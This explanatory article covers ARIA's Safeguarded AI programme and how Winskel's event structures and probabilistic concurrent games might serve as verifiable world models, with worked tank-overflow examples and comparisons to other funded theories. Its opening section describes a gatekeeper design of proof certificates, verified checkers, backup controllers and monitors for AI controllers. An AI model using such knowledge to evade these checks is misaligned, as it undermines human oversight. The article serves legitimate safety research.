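# Glynn Winskel's event structures and the world-modelling theories of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

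## What did Safeguarded AI ask of its theorists, and where does the event-structure project stand in it?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funding body sponsored by the UK government. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, launched it in 2024. He thought engineers could hold a powerful AI system to the standard they already apply to critical infrastructure, with a quantitative, checkable argument that the chance of harm is acceptably low. Such an argument needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and Dalrymple thought existing modelling languages were too narrow to provide one. ARIA therefore funded mathematicians and computer scientists to look for better languages. In August 2026, ARIA's list of the programme's funded research, *Safeguarded AI*, had 22 projects in this theory strand,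 TA1.1. One of them is "Event Structures as World Models", led by Alex Kavvos of the University of Bristol. An event structure describes a process as a set of events and specifies which events depend on others and which can occur together. The computer scientist Glynn Winskel helped to found the theory of event structures.

### The gatekeeper plan

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) criticised how developers test AI, taking two common methods as examples. In an evaluation, testers give a model a finite set of prompts and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. A bad result reveals a problem, but a good one gives little assurance, because users will try other prompts and build software that calls the model repeatedly in ways nobody tested. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst outputs they can, leaves the same gap and takes a great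 deal of human time. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions, which a proof can establish but case-by-case testing cannot.

The first step towards that proof is a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the states the relevant part of the world can be in and how those states change. Domain experts write it with the help of AI models tuned for the job. For electricity balancing, one of the applications Dalrymple had in mind, it would have to cover supply, demand, storage and disturbances on the network. People must be able to read and audit the model, since every later step relies on its description of what might happen.

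Next comes the specification, a formal statement of what must or must not happen. Dalrymple wanted it to refer to the world. A specification that mentions only an AI system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as robustness to maliciously altered inputs, but no physical kind of safety. The typical specification in his plan is conditional. Write x(t) for the state of the system at time t. If a condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that B holds at a later time t₁ must lie in a stated range:

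A(x(t₀)) ⇒ p ≤ Pr[B(x(t₁))] ≤ q

He also wanted to express comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, such as an upper bound on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

AI systems then train a controller, normally one containing a neural network, and search for a proof that the controller, placed in the world model, meets the specification. The search produces a proof certificate, which contains the answer and enough supporting data for a very simple algorithm to confirm it. Checking the certificate is much easier than finding it, just as multiplying the factors of a large number is easier than finding them. A small, formally verified program accepts or rejects the certificate. Because this program rejects faulty proofs, developers can leave the search to AI systems they neither understand nor trust.

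Dalrymple called the safeguard built in this way a "gatekeeper". It is meant to predict the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within limits people have agreed. It has three AI components, for modelling, proof search and training controllers that are easy to verify. After deployment, if the system cannot verify that its high-performance controller is safe in some situation, a backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over. Monitors also compare incoming data with the world model to detect when the model no longer matches reality.

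He was not certain that AI could find full proofs for complex systems, so he also allowed a recorded run of a randomised algorithm whose estimates provably approach the right answer as it runs longer. This is a weaker certificate than a proof because the estimate may still be inaccurate when the run stops.

### What ARIA asked the theorists for

The theory strand came first because the rest of the programme depended on its output. Before inviting proposals, Dalrymple gathered researchers in Birmingham on 4 and 5 March 2024 to find problems that a few students could tackle in three to 24 months. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) records the meeting's premise that the languages then used for "digital twins", software replicas of physical systems, could not express or keep track of probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural controllers. The participants came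 mostly from applied category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies systems through the ways they compose.

By the end, ARIA saw an "emerging consensus" on the form of an answer. Systems and specifications would each form a double category, a structure with two kinds of arrow, one for systems that connect interfaces and one for translations between interfaces. Their meaning would come from something like spans. A span between two interfaces is a collection of behaviours with a map to each interface, which sends each behaviour to the part of it visible there. A system would satisfy a specification when a suitable map exists from the system's behaviours to the permitted ones, and a proof certificate would describe such a map.

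Event structures do not appear in the report, but one stretch goal in it is relevant to them. A group working on specifications about time proposed finding a way to extract a notion of time from a kind of system that has no time axis. An event structure is such a system, because it orders events by dependency and has no clock. The group expected the work to take three more person-years.

ARIA followed on 11 April with its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), in which it asked for a syntax and a semantics. The syntax was to consist of operations for building large models out of small ones, stored in a form that supports version control. The semantics was to define exactly what each expression means. ARIA wanted the eventual language to cover many kinds of model that separate research communities now use, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets (in which transitions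 consume and produce tokens), causal models and games between several players. The language also had to represent neural networks of about 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes.

Uncertainty was the hardest part of the request. World models had to combine probability with nondeterminism, meaning a choice among possibilities to which nobody can assign probabilities, and with partiality, where a process may never yield a result. ARIA suggested sets of probability distributions as a baseline. A world model then stands for a whole class 𝓜 of probabilistic models, and a system counts as safe only if the bound holds for every one of them:

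Pr_M[harm] ≤ ε for all M in 𝓜

Here ε is the level of risk that society has agreed to accept. The two kinds of uncertainty, probability and nondeterminism, are awkward to combine mathematically. Each has an algebra in which the order of two independent unknowns makes no difference, but previously known combinations lost that property. The Birmingham report credits people around the programme with finding, only months before the meeting, a combination that keeps it.

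ARIA described three ways in which models should compose. A system may switch between modes, such as normal running and emergency; several systems may run side by side and have to agree where they interact; or one system's output may set another's parameters. The second is the usual subject of concurrency theory, and the one to which event structures are most obviously suited.

The language should also let users prove that one model is a sound abstraction of another, meaning that the simpler model allows every behaviour of the detailed one and perhaps some others. ARIA later stated the aim for the whole strand as being able to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. The extra behaviours make a controller harder to design, since it must be safe even against events that could never happen, but a proof about the simple model then carries over to the detailed one. If the model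 leaves out a real behaviour, this inference fails, and checking the certificate will not reveal the omission. Version control was to apply to the proofs as well, so that a small change to one component would require only a small repair to the certificate for the whole.

No applicant had to deliver all this. ARIA wanted each project to take one problem that was "plausibly critical" to the whole, and planned for a single lead author to assemble the results into a dissertation-length definition of the languages. It set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year, expected to make 10 to 16 awards, and estimated £1.9 million for a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026. Its list of welcome themes includes generalisations of Petri nets and doesn't mention event structures, although ARIA invited other approaches too. It warned against any approach in serious "conceptual friction" with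 probabilistic or causal modelling. Event structures include causal dependency in their definition, but probability has to be added.

### The cohort and the people behind the event-structure project

ARIA funded more projects than it had forecast. Of the 22 on its August 2026 list, it marked 15 as active and seven as closed, without giving reasons. Some may have closed only because the first phase had a fixed end. Judging by their titles, two of the closed projects, one led by Nobuko Yoshida at Oxford and the other by Alexandra Silva at University College London and Cornell, were about distributed processes or systems. Among the active projects, only Kavvos's and one on Petri nets are named after a classic model of concurrency.

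The event-structure project was on ARIA's online list of active projects by November 2025. First-phase funding was due to end that September, so the project's money probably came from the second phase, though the list does not distinguish the phases or give award sizes. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives figures for three other projects, with £682,000 for Sam Staton's work on categorical probability, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents and £85,000 for Yoshida's. These grants vary eightfold even within one university, so they are no sensible basis for estimating Kavvos's.

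Kavvos's University of Bristol profile lists his fields as programming languages, type theory, logic and category theory, and shows three research projects under his direction. One ran from December 2023 to May 2026, beginning before ARIA's call. The other two ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and from October 2025 to September 2026, dates that closely match the two phases of TA1.1. But the entries have no titles and don't mention ARIA, so the match only suggests a connection.

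Winskel's connection is to the mathematics. He set out event structures with Mogens Nielsen and Gordon Plotkin in a 1981 paper that related them to Petri nets and to domain theory, the mathematics of partial information in computation. He is now at Queen Mary University of London, whose *Publications* page for him lists a textbook on the semantics of programming languages in 1993, event structures with symmetry in 2007, strategies for concurrent games from 2011, and then probabilistic and quantum versions of those strategies. *Concurrent Strategies as Street Fibrations* (Paquet and Winskel, 2026) continues the work on games. Two other leaders in the ARIA cohort have written papers with him, Staton on symmetry in event structures and Nicola Gambino of Manchester on category theory.

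Kavvos leads the ARIA project, and its title refers to a theory Winskel helped to create, but whether Winskel has a part in the project is unconfirmed. Only Kavvos appears on the August 2026 list. This is weak evidence about the team, because an earlier list, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, included Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind, David Spivak and James Fairbanks as team members on David Jaz Myers's project, and none of them appears in the later version. However, Winskel's publication list runs to November 2026 and has no entry under the project's name.

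### The change of direction

The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single institution that would train AI systems to write world models and find proofs, but Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought that most of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway and that the money would be better spent on the tools. He expanded the tools, originally meant for controlling physical systems, into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance that would cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure that communicates over the open internet.

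ARIA next changed the applications strand. It announced on the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would drop the planned second round of cyber-physical applications and concentrate on cybersecurity. Its reason was that progress at the frontier had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Dalrymple stepped back to become technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA promised that the theorists' contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

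Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, published in May 2026, added a political reason for the pivot. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. Her request to the theorists is close to the original one. She wants a "meta-ontology", a common base on which people can define and combine specialised modelling languages, rather than one fixed vocabulary for describing the world. It should allow infinite and continuous state spaces, restricted only by σ-compactness, a mild technical condition that the real line meets because it is a countable union of closed, bounded intervals. The programme is still betting on category theory and diagrams, and the deliverable is still a reference definition of the languages, now with a library of results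 about how models compose.

The examples have changed more than the request. Among other things, Ammann wants to extend verification from single-process programs to "true concurrency", the usual name for theories that represent events as independent of one another instead of listing every order in which they could occur. Her list of possible applications includes distributed protocols, algorithms that let several processors share data without locks, and the memory behaviour of multicore chips. She concedes that it may be intractable to find a closed-form proof that a complex concurrent program preserves its invariants, the properties that must always hold, in every possible order of execution. Event structures were designed for problems more like these than like balancing a power grid. The cybersecurity teams may still not use them, since Ammann describes those teams as applying the methods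 available now and the theory as a long-horizon bet, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

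## What is an event structure, and how could one serve as a world model?

Suppose a controller fills a tank with a pump. The tank's safety valve can stick (event a), and the alarm that should report a high level can fail (event b). If both faults occur and the controller keeps pumping (event k), the tank may overflow (event c). Neither fault causes the other, and the controller can keep pumping whether or not either has occurred. An event structure records these facts but leaves out clock times, pressures and water levels.

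Winskel, in *On Probabilistic Distributed Strategies* (2015), defines an event structure as a triple (E, ≤, Con). E is a set of events. Each event is a single occurrence, so pumping today and pumping tomorrow are two events. The relation ≤ is causal dependency: e′ ≤ e means that e cannot occur unless e′ has occurred. It is a partial order, which rules out loops where two different events wait for each other. Con contains the finite sets of events that can occur together, which Winskel calls consistent. There are four axioms:

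- Every event has finitely many causes: {e′ | e′ ≤ e} is finite for each e.
- No event is impossible in itself: {e} ∈ Con for each e.
- Part of a consistent set is consistent: if X ∈ Con and Y ⊆ X, then Y ∈ Con.
- Adding a cause never spoils consistency: if X ∈ Con, e′ ∈ X and e ≤ e′, then X ∪ {e} ∈ Con.

For the tank, E = {a, b, k, c}, the overflow c depends on a, b and k, and every set of events is consistent. In other systems, Con rules out some sets of events. *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, 2016) describes a drinks machine that takes a coin and then unpredictably delivers either coffee or tea. Both drinks depend on the coin, but no consistent set contains both. Con can also rule out a set of events even when every pair in it is consistent, as when a circuit can power any two of three pumps but not all three.

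A configuration is a possible history so far. It is a set x of events whose finite subsets are all consistent and which contains every cause of its members, so that e′ ≤ e ∈ x implies e′ ∈ x. The tank has nine configurations: the eight subsets of {a, b, k} and the full set {a, b, k, c}. The set {a, c} is not a configuration, because the tank cannot overflow before the alarm has failed and the controller has kept pumping.

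An event can happen only after all of its causes have happened, not just one of them. If heavy rain could also flood the tank, the modeller would have to add a second overflow event with rain as its cause and include both events in the safety specification. This restriction gives each event only one causal history, so, as Castellan and colleagues point out, a modeller can hide some of the events and still have an event structure. The theory relies on hiding when it joins systems together.

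### One picture instead of many orderings

Models of concurrent systems more commonly list the sequences in which events can occur. If the valve and the alarm fail independently, such a model needs one sequence in which the valve fails first and another in which the alarm does. An event structure includes both failures with no arrow between them. Winskel calls such events concurrent, meaning that they can occur together and neither depends on the other.

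The difference grows quickly with more events. Castellan and colleagues put a coffee machine beside a tea machine, each of which takes a coin and then delivers its drink. The event structure has four events and two arrows. A sequence model has six complete runs, or 19 runs including unfinished ones. Ten independent events have 3,628,800 orderings. This rapid growth is called the state explosion problem, and it is a main obstacle for software that checks concurrent systems by exploring sequences. Castellan and colleagues also complain that a list of runs is unreadable because it obscures which events depend on which.

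However, an event structure only shortens the description. Ten independent events still have 1,024 configurations, and an exhaustive checker must visit all of them.

A basic sequence model also can't distinguish two crews working independently from one crew that does both jobs in either order. Event structures can. The single crew's event structure has four events, with one ordered pair for each choice of order, and the two pairs exclude each other. This distinction can matter for safety. If the danger lies in both jobs going on at once, an engineer would want a model that separates the two cases. Winskel (2020), in *Event Structures and Games*, lists security protocols, distributed computation and weak memory (the loose ordering of memory operations on multicore chips) among the applications of event structures. All three are close to what Ammann now wants the programme to verify.

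### Games between concurrent processes

An event structure by itself describes a closed system. Silvain Rideau and Winskel introduced games on event structures in 2011 to describe systems that respond to something outside them. In his talk *Concurrent strategies* that year, Winskel (2011) explained that he wanted two teams to be able to interact in a distributed way, without having to alternate moves as chess players do.

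An event structure becomes a game when each event is given a polarity, + for a move of Player and − for a move of Opponent. The game specifies which moves exist, who makes them and the constraints on both sides. *Distributed Games and Strategies* (Winskel, 2016) sets out the usual reading, in which Player is the part of a system that people can program and Opponent is the environment they can't control.

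A strategy describes how Player behaves in a game A. It consists of a second event structure S and a map σ: S → A that assigns each event of S to the move it carries out. The map preserves polarity, takes configurations to configurations and never sends two events in one history to the same move. Rideau and Winskel needed a separate structure because adding arrows to the game cannot describe every strategy. Suppose Player wants to answer if Opponent makes either of two moves. An event can occur only after all its causes, so S must contain two mutually exclusive versions of the answer, one for each of Opponent's moves.

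Not every such map is a sensible strategy. Suppose Player and Opponent each have one move, and neither move depends on the other in the game. Player may wait for Opponent before moving, but a map that makes Opponent wait for Player is suspect, because neither side of a distributed system can hold back the other. Two conditions exclude cases like this. Receptivity means that whenever the game allows Opponent a move, the strategy accepts it. Innocence, which Castellan and colleagues call courtesy, means that a strategy may add a direct dependency to those in the game only where a Player move waits for an Opponent move.

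Rideau and Winskel derived these conditions from a requirement on how strategies combine. Write A⊥ for the game A with the two roles swapped, and A ∥ B for two games side by side with no links between them. A strategy from A to B is then a strategy in A⊥ ∥ B. Given a strategy σ from A to B and a strategy τ from B to C, composition has two steps:

1. *Interaction.* σ and τ meet in B, where a Player move for one is an Opponent move for the other. The construction matches these moves and keeps the histories that satisfy the causal demands of both. If σ is waiting for τ and τ for σ, the demands form a loop and neither move occurs.
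2. *Hiding.* The events in B disappear from view, but their effects remain. If an event in A led to one in C by way of B, the composite has a dependency from the first to the last.

Composition should have an identity, a strategy that changes nothing when composed with another. The natural candidate is the copycat strategy from A to A, which makes each Player move in one copy of A only after the matching Opponent move in the other copy. But copycat accepts Opponent's moves at once, so composing it with the suspect map that made Opponent wait removes the wait and changes the map's behaviour. Copycat leaves a map unchanged exactly when the map is receptive and innocent.

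Under these conditions, strategies form a bicategory, so regrouping a chain of compositions gives the same result up to a renaming of events. ARIA wanted to build large models from small ones, and modellers who do this need to know that the order of assembly doesn't affect the result.

Long-running systems are also difficult to model, because a controller that pumps a thousand times needs a thousand distinct events. Symmetry lets a modeller declare some of those events interchangeable, but it complicates the laws of composition. In 2026, Paquet and Winskel worked out exactly which strategies still have copycat as an identity for composition in games with symmetry.

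### The world and the controller as two strategies

ARIA's list gives no technical content, so it is unclear how Kavvos means to use this theory. *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation* (Kavvos, 2026), written with a Bristol co-author and partly funded by an ARIA grant, studies how to relate logical statements about one system to statements about another. The systems are Kripke frames, which consist of states and transitions between them. Such a method could help carry a specification from one world model to another with the same behaviour, but it does not explain what the world model would be.

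Winskel's published theory suggests an answer, though this is an inference and not a documented plan of the project. The game would be the interface between the world and the controller, with the world model as a strategy on one side and the controller as a strategy on the other. Winskel (2022), in *Making Concurrency Functional*, summarises his approach in similar terms, with constraints as games and processes as strategies. He also gives process against environment as one reading of Player against Opponent.

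For a world model, it is convenient to reverse the usual roles and let Player be the world and Opponent the controller. Engineers may know how often a valve sticks, but they want a guarantee that holds whatever the controller does. Either choice works mathematically, since swapping the roles only turns A into A⊥.

In the tank game, a, b and c are Player moves and k is an Opponent move. The dependencies of c on a and b must already be part of the game, because an innocent strategy cannot add a dependency between two Player moves. The world strategy can, however, add the dependency of c on k. Receptivity means that the world model must also specify what follows whenever the interface allows the controller to pump, so a modeller cannot make a system look safe by leaving out an inconvenient action.

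The controller's strategy can make k depend on events in the world. For example, it could pump only while the valve works, but the model would then need a separate event for the valve passing a test. A controller that waited for an overflow before it pumped would never pump, since c needs k and k would need c. Winskel also has a version with imperfect information, where each move has a level of access and a strategy cannot depend on moves it has no access to. This version could model a controller that detects the alarm but not the state of the valve.

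Without probability, a specification can be a set of winning configurations, in this case those without c. A strategy is winning if it always ends in one of them, whatever the other side does. The controller that never pumps is a winning strategy for the tank, but it isn't useful. For most real systems, the interesting specifications allow a small risk, so expressing them requires probabilities.

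### Adding probability

A valuation v assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each finite configuration. *Non-deterministic, probabilistic, and quantum effects through the lens of event structures* (2024) explains that, in a system with no Opponent, v(x) is the probability of reaching at least x. The history may include more than x, so the same history can count towards several configurations, and their values need not add up to 1.

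Winskel sets two conditions for such a system. One is v(∅) = 1, since every history includes at least nothing. The other concerns what he calls the drop. Take a configuration y and two larger ones, x₁ and x₂. The probability that the history includes y but neither x₁ nor x₂ is

d(y; x₁, x₂) = v(y) − v(x₁) − v(x₂) + v(x₁ ∪ x₂)

The last term restores the histories that include both x₁ and x₂, which the formula has subtracted twice. If x₁ and x₂ conflict, their union is not a configuration and the term drops out. For n larger configurations the formula continues in the same alternating way:

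d(y; x₁, …, xₙ) = v(y) − Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) v(⋃ xᵢ)

The sum runs over every nonempty set I of indices for which the union of the xᵢ with i in I is a configuration. The condition requires every drop to be nonnegative, because a drop is a probability. This only needs to be checked when each xᵢ adds a single event to y.

For the drinks machine, this means the values for coffee and tea cannot add up to more than the value for the coin. They can add up to less, in which case the machine sometimes takes the coin and delivers nothing. ARIA had asked for this kind of partiality.

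Opponent's moves need different treatment, because Player doesn't know how likely they are. Winskel's solution is to require that they leave v unchanged:

v(x) = v(y) whenever y adds only Opponent moves to x

The drop condition then applies only where the added moves are Player's. With Opponent in the system, v(x) is the probability of reaching at least x, conditional on the Opponent moves in x. So v({k}) = 1 means that, if the controller pumps, reaching {k} depends on no uncertain move by the world. It does not mean that the controller is certain to pump. Probabilistic strategies thus combine probability with the nondeterminism that ARIA found so awkward, by giving probabilities to the world's moves but none to the controller's until somebody chooses a controller.

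Once somebody does, the controller's strategy has its own valuation, and the probability of a joint history is the product of the two valuations. The result is an ordinary probabilistic event structure with no open choices left.

The rule about Opponent's moves implies that if a Player move and an Opponent move are concurrent, they must also be statistically independent. In the tank, pumping cannot change the chance that the valve sticks, because a does not depend on k. If pumping strained the real valve, the modeller would have to add another event, sticking under load, with k as a cause.

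Winskel also restricts probabilistic strategies to race-free games, in which a Player move and an Opponent move that are both possible can always occur together. The tank game is race-free, but it would contain a race if the controller had an emergency stop, and the stop and the overflow each prevented the other. The outcome would then depend on which came first, and a valuation contains no information about how quickly events occur. Winskel expects that handling such races would require attaching rates to events.

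### The tank with numbers

Suppose the valve sticks with probability 0.1 and the alarm fails with probability 0.05, so v({a}) = 0.1 and v({b}) = 0.05. Once both faults have occurred and the controller has kept pumping, the tank overflows with probability 0.8. The specification allows an overflow probability of at most 0.01.

If the two faults are statistically independent, v({a, b}) = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Pumping is an Opponent move, so v({a, b, k}) is also 0.005. Therefore

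v({a, b, k, c}) = 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004

The actual probability of overflow is this multiplied by the probability that the controller keeps pumping given those faults. That factor is at most 1, so the probability of overflow is at most 0.004 and the system meets the specification. The bound holds for every controller that can play this game, even a hostile one that starts to pump only after both faults have occurred.

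But the calculation assumed that the faults are statistically independent, and the event structure shows only that neither causes the other. The same power surge might damage both devices, or the same technician might neglect them. Suppose v({a, b}) is really 0.04. Each fault is as common as before, but the alarm now fails in 40% of the cases where the valve sticks, up from 5%. The bound on overflow becomes 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, more than three times the limit.

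| | v({a, b}) | Neither fault | Bound on overflow | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Correlated faults | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.032 | No |
| Largest overlap possible | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 | No |

The column for neither fault is the drop from ∅ to {a} and {b}, which for independent faults is 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 + 0.005. It rises as the correlation gets stronger, because faults that coincide leave more runs with no fault, so an operator who counted only fault-free runs would think the more dangerous tank was the better one.

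All three valuations satisfy Winskel's conditions. His rule that causally independent moves are also statistically independent applies only between a Player move and an Opponent move. Here a and b are both Player moves, for which the drop condition requires only that v({a, b}) lie between 0 and 0.05. If the real faults were correlated, checking the certificate for the 0.004 bound would not reveal the correlation.

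The modeller could include the power surge as an event that causes both faults, which would show the correlation in the diagram, but no axiom requires this. A cautious modeller who doesn't know about the surge could use the largest value of v({a, b}) that the conditions permit and accept a bound of 0.04. To meet the limit of 0.01, v({a, b}) must be at most 0.0125, so someone has to find out whether the alarm fails in more than one in eight of the cases where the valve sticks.

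## How does it differ from the other funded theories, and where do they fit together?

The tank model has no water level and no clock, and it takes as given the probability that two faults occur together. Other TA1.1 projects start from these quantities. Four are useful comparisons: David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory, Sam Staton's categorical probability, Amar Hadzihasanovic's multimodal Petri nets and Nicola Gambino's profunctors.

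### What each theory takes as basic

An event structure is one kind of model. Myers is building a framework for many kinds, which he now calls the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) let the modeller decide what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces can connect and what counts as a map from one system to another. The framework covers Petri nets and Moore machines, which hold a state, display an output and update the state when they receive an input. The kind of system the modeller chooses determines how uncertainty and time are treated. For example, differential equations use continuous time, while Moore machines use discrete steps.

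Libkind and Myers criticise earlier theories for neglecting the maps between systems. Such a map can show that a simple model approximates a detailed one. A trajectory is also a map, and so is a barrier function, which certifies that a system stays out of a danger zone. One structure therefore contains the model, its behaviour and its certificate, and mathematicians can use it to study when certificates for the parts combine into one for the whole.

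Randomness has been awkward to add. In *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, Wang (2025) wanted a trajectory to give the joint distribution of the states at different times, not just a separate distribution for each time. Suppose a pump is broken with probability 0.1 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday. The chance that it is broken on at least one of those days could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how often it is broken on both. When Wang joins two systems, he assumes that their trajectories are independent once the behaviour they share is known. For the tank, this would make the two faults independent unless the shared behaviour included the power surge.

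Staton's project starts from probability. According to the University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, his team is working on bounds for the probability of unsafe behaviour, on systems that evolve randomly over time, and on version control for both. The basic object in categorical probability is usually a Markov kernel, which gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Kernels compose in sequence or side by side.

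Team member Jack Liell-Cock and Staton handle unknowns that have no probabilities by naming them. Suppose the tank's valve sticks with probability 0.2 in hot weather and 0.01 in cold, the alarm fails with probability 0.01 in hot weather and 0.2 in cold, and the faults are otherwise independent. Nobody can put a probability on the weather. If both devices refer to the same named choice, they both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, whatever the weather. A model without that connection has to allow for hot weather at the valve and cold weather at the alarm, so its worst case is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Multiplying by the tank's 0.8 chance of overflow gives bounds of 0.0016 and 0.032, and only the model with the named choice meets the limit of 0.01. An event structure can get the same result if "hot" and "cold" are mutually exclusive Opponent moves, because a valuation gives Opponent's moves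 no probability.

Hadzihasanovic's project is closer to event structures. It is meant to produce a diagrammatic syntax for Petri nets that change mode or phase, according to ARIA's summary, quoted in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025). A change of mode alters which places, events and interactions are available, as when a plant goes from normal running to an emergency shutdown.

ARIA (2026) has since said that the programme is investing in another extension, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. In these nets, each token carries data, called its colour. A transition fires after a random delay, and the data can change according to a differential equation while the token is in a place. For example, a delivery van's chance of breaking down could depend on its age and the time since its last service. ARIA's examples include a supply chain for industrial gas, a truck fleet and a semiconductor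 factory.

ARIA's list gives only the title of Gambino's project, "Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI". While an ordinary relation specifies only whether x is related to y, a profunctor gives the set of ways they are related and describes how these ways change as x and y move along the arrows of their categories. When two profunctors are composed, a way from x to z consists of a way from x to some middle object y and a way from y to z. Pairs that differ only by a move along an arrow in the middle count as the same. The definition does not include probability or time.

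| Theory | Basic object | How parts compose | Uncertainty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event structures | Events, their causes and the sets that can occur together | Strategies interact in a shared game, whose events then disappear from view | A valuation for Player's moves, no probabilities for Opponent's | Causal order, no clock |
| Double categorical systems theory (Myers) | A system with an interface | Interactions connect the interfaces | Depends on the kind of system chosen | Depends on the kind of system chosen |
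| Categorical probability (Staton) | A random process from inputs to outputs | In sequence or side by side | Built in, with named choices for unknowns that have no probabilities | Random change of state over time |
| Multimodal Petri nets (Hadzihasanovic) | Places, transitions and tokens, in several modes | Plain nets can be glued at shared places | None in a plain net; ARIA's stochastic nets add random delays | Order of firing and changes of mode; ARIA's stochastic nets add durations |
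| Profunctors (Gambino) | A set of ways in which two objects are related | Matching at a shared middle object | None in the basic definition | None in the basic definition |

### From Petri nets to events

The oldest link is between event structures and Petri nets, and dates from the 1981 paper by Nielsen, Plotkin and Winskel. Unfolding a net starts with its initial tokens and adds a new event each time a transition can fire. The event's causes are the earlier events that produced the tokens it consumes.

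ARIA's simplest example is a pedestrian traffic light with two places, Red and Green, and one token that moves between them. It unfolds into an endless chain of events: the first switch to green, the first switch to red, the second switch to green, and so on. Two transitions that need the same token become events that exclude each other, while transitions that use different tokens become concurrent events. If a place holds two identical tokens, the unfolding has a separate event for consuming each one, even when it doesn't matter which is consumed. Winskel's symmetry can be used to mark such events as interchangeable.

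Unfolding one of ARIA's stochastic nets this way loses information about timing. Suppose a full tank overflows at a rate of one per hour and drains at a rate of three per hour, with exponentially distributed delays. The overflow comes first with probability 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. An event structure can represent this as two mutually exclusive events with values 0.25 and 0.75. But it no longer contains the probability that the tank overflows within ten minutes, about 0.12, which a specification with a deadline would need. And if draining were the controller's move, the two events would be in a race of the kind that Winskel excludes from probabilistic strategies.

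Data are easier to add back to event structures than durations are. In *Making Concurrency Functional*, Winskel attaches a space of possible values to each move and a map to each step from one configuration to a larger one. If these maps are Markov kernels, a move such as "read the water level" can produce a real number with a continuous distribution. The event structure determines which kernels feed into which. Since a sound interaction has no causal loops, the dependencies between data have no loops either.

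This connects event structures directly to categorical probability. It is also relevant to Ohad Kammar's TA1.1 project, now closed, which planned to build a modelling language on quasi-Borel spaces. These extend the usual spaces of probability theory so that functions can be random. Winskel argues that concurrent games already have enough structure of this kind to work with the usual spaces.

### Strategies as profunctors

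Paquet and Winskel turn each game into a category whose objects are configurations, or positions in the game, and whose arrows add Player moves, remove Opponent moves or exchange symmetric events. They prove that copycat works as an identity for a map, in the weaker of their two senses, exactly when the map induces a Street fibration over this category. Roughly, if a history of the strategy lies over a position in the game, every arrow into that position comes from an arrow between histories, which is unique up to symmetry.

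That makes it easy to read a strategy from A to B as a profunctor, which assigns to each pair of positions, one in A and one in B, the strategy's histories that lie over them. However, composing two strategies and then reading the result as a profunctor can give a different answer from composing their profunctors.

Suppose one controller starts a pump only after a valve has opened. A second controller waits for the pump to start, then opens the valve and reports that water is flowing. As strategies, they wait for each other forever, and the second never reports flowing water. Composing their profunctors loses the order of events that causes this deadlock, because it only matches histories that agree on the shared events. Each controller has a history in which the pump has started and the valve has opened, so the composite includes a report of flowing water.

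Paquet and Winskel have a map from the histories of the composed strategy to the composite of the profunctors, so the composite includes every position the real system can reach, along with some it can't. This error is acceptable when proving safety, and it gives the sound over-approximation that ARIA asked for, at least before anyone adds probabilities. It would be a mistake to use the same reading to prove that water eventually flows.

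The problem comes from systems that respond to each other. If every move in each game belongs to Player, a strategy from A to B takes input from A and produces output in B. Winskel shows that composing these strategies agrees with composing profunctors. A unified semantics based on profunctors could include such one-way processes without loss, but would need extra causal information to detect a deadlock between two controllers.

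### Strategies as lenses, optics and open games

Functional programmers have their own tools for two-way communication, and Winskel recovers several of them by restricting the games. Take games in which Player's moves form one part and Opponent's another, and forbid Player's moves to depend on Opponent's. He compares this to two rooms with a one-way mirror between them. A deterministic strategy from A to B then consists of two functions:

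f: A₁ → B₁  and  g: A₁ × B₂ → A₂

A₁ and B₁ stand for the configurations of the Player parts, and A₂ and B₂ for those of the Opponent parts. The pair of functions f and g is called a lens. Suppose A₁ contains a tank's water level and temperature, and an operator sees only the level. If the level is 7 and the temperature is 20, f returns 7. If the operator corrects the level to 5, g returns the full record with the new level, (5, 20). When two lenses compose, information passes forward through both and corrections come back in reverse order, so the composite's second function is g(x, g′(f(x), y)).

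Libkind and Myers use lenses to connect Moore machines, so their theory overlaps with Winskel's. The overlap is only partial because Winskel's functions must be stable, which means roughly that each piece of output depends on a definite smallest piece of input.

Dropping the requirement that strategies be deterministic gives optics. Suppose the display picks one of two level sensors at random, and the operator's correction has to reset the same sensor. A lens has nowhere to store the random choice, but an optic has a private memory that carries it from the forward part to the backward part.

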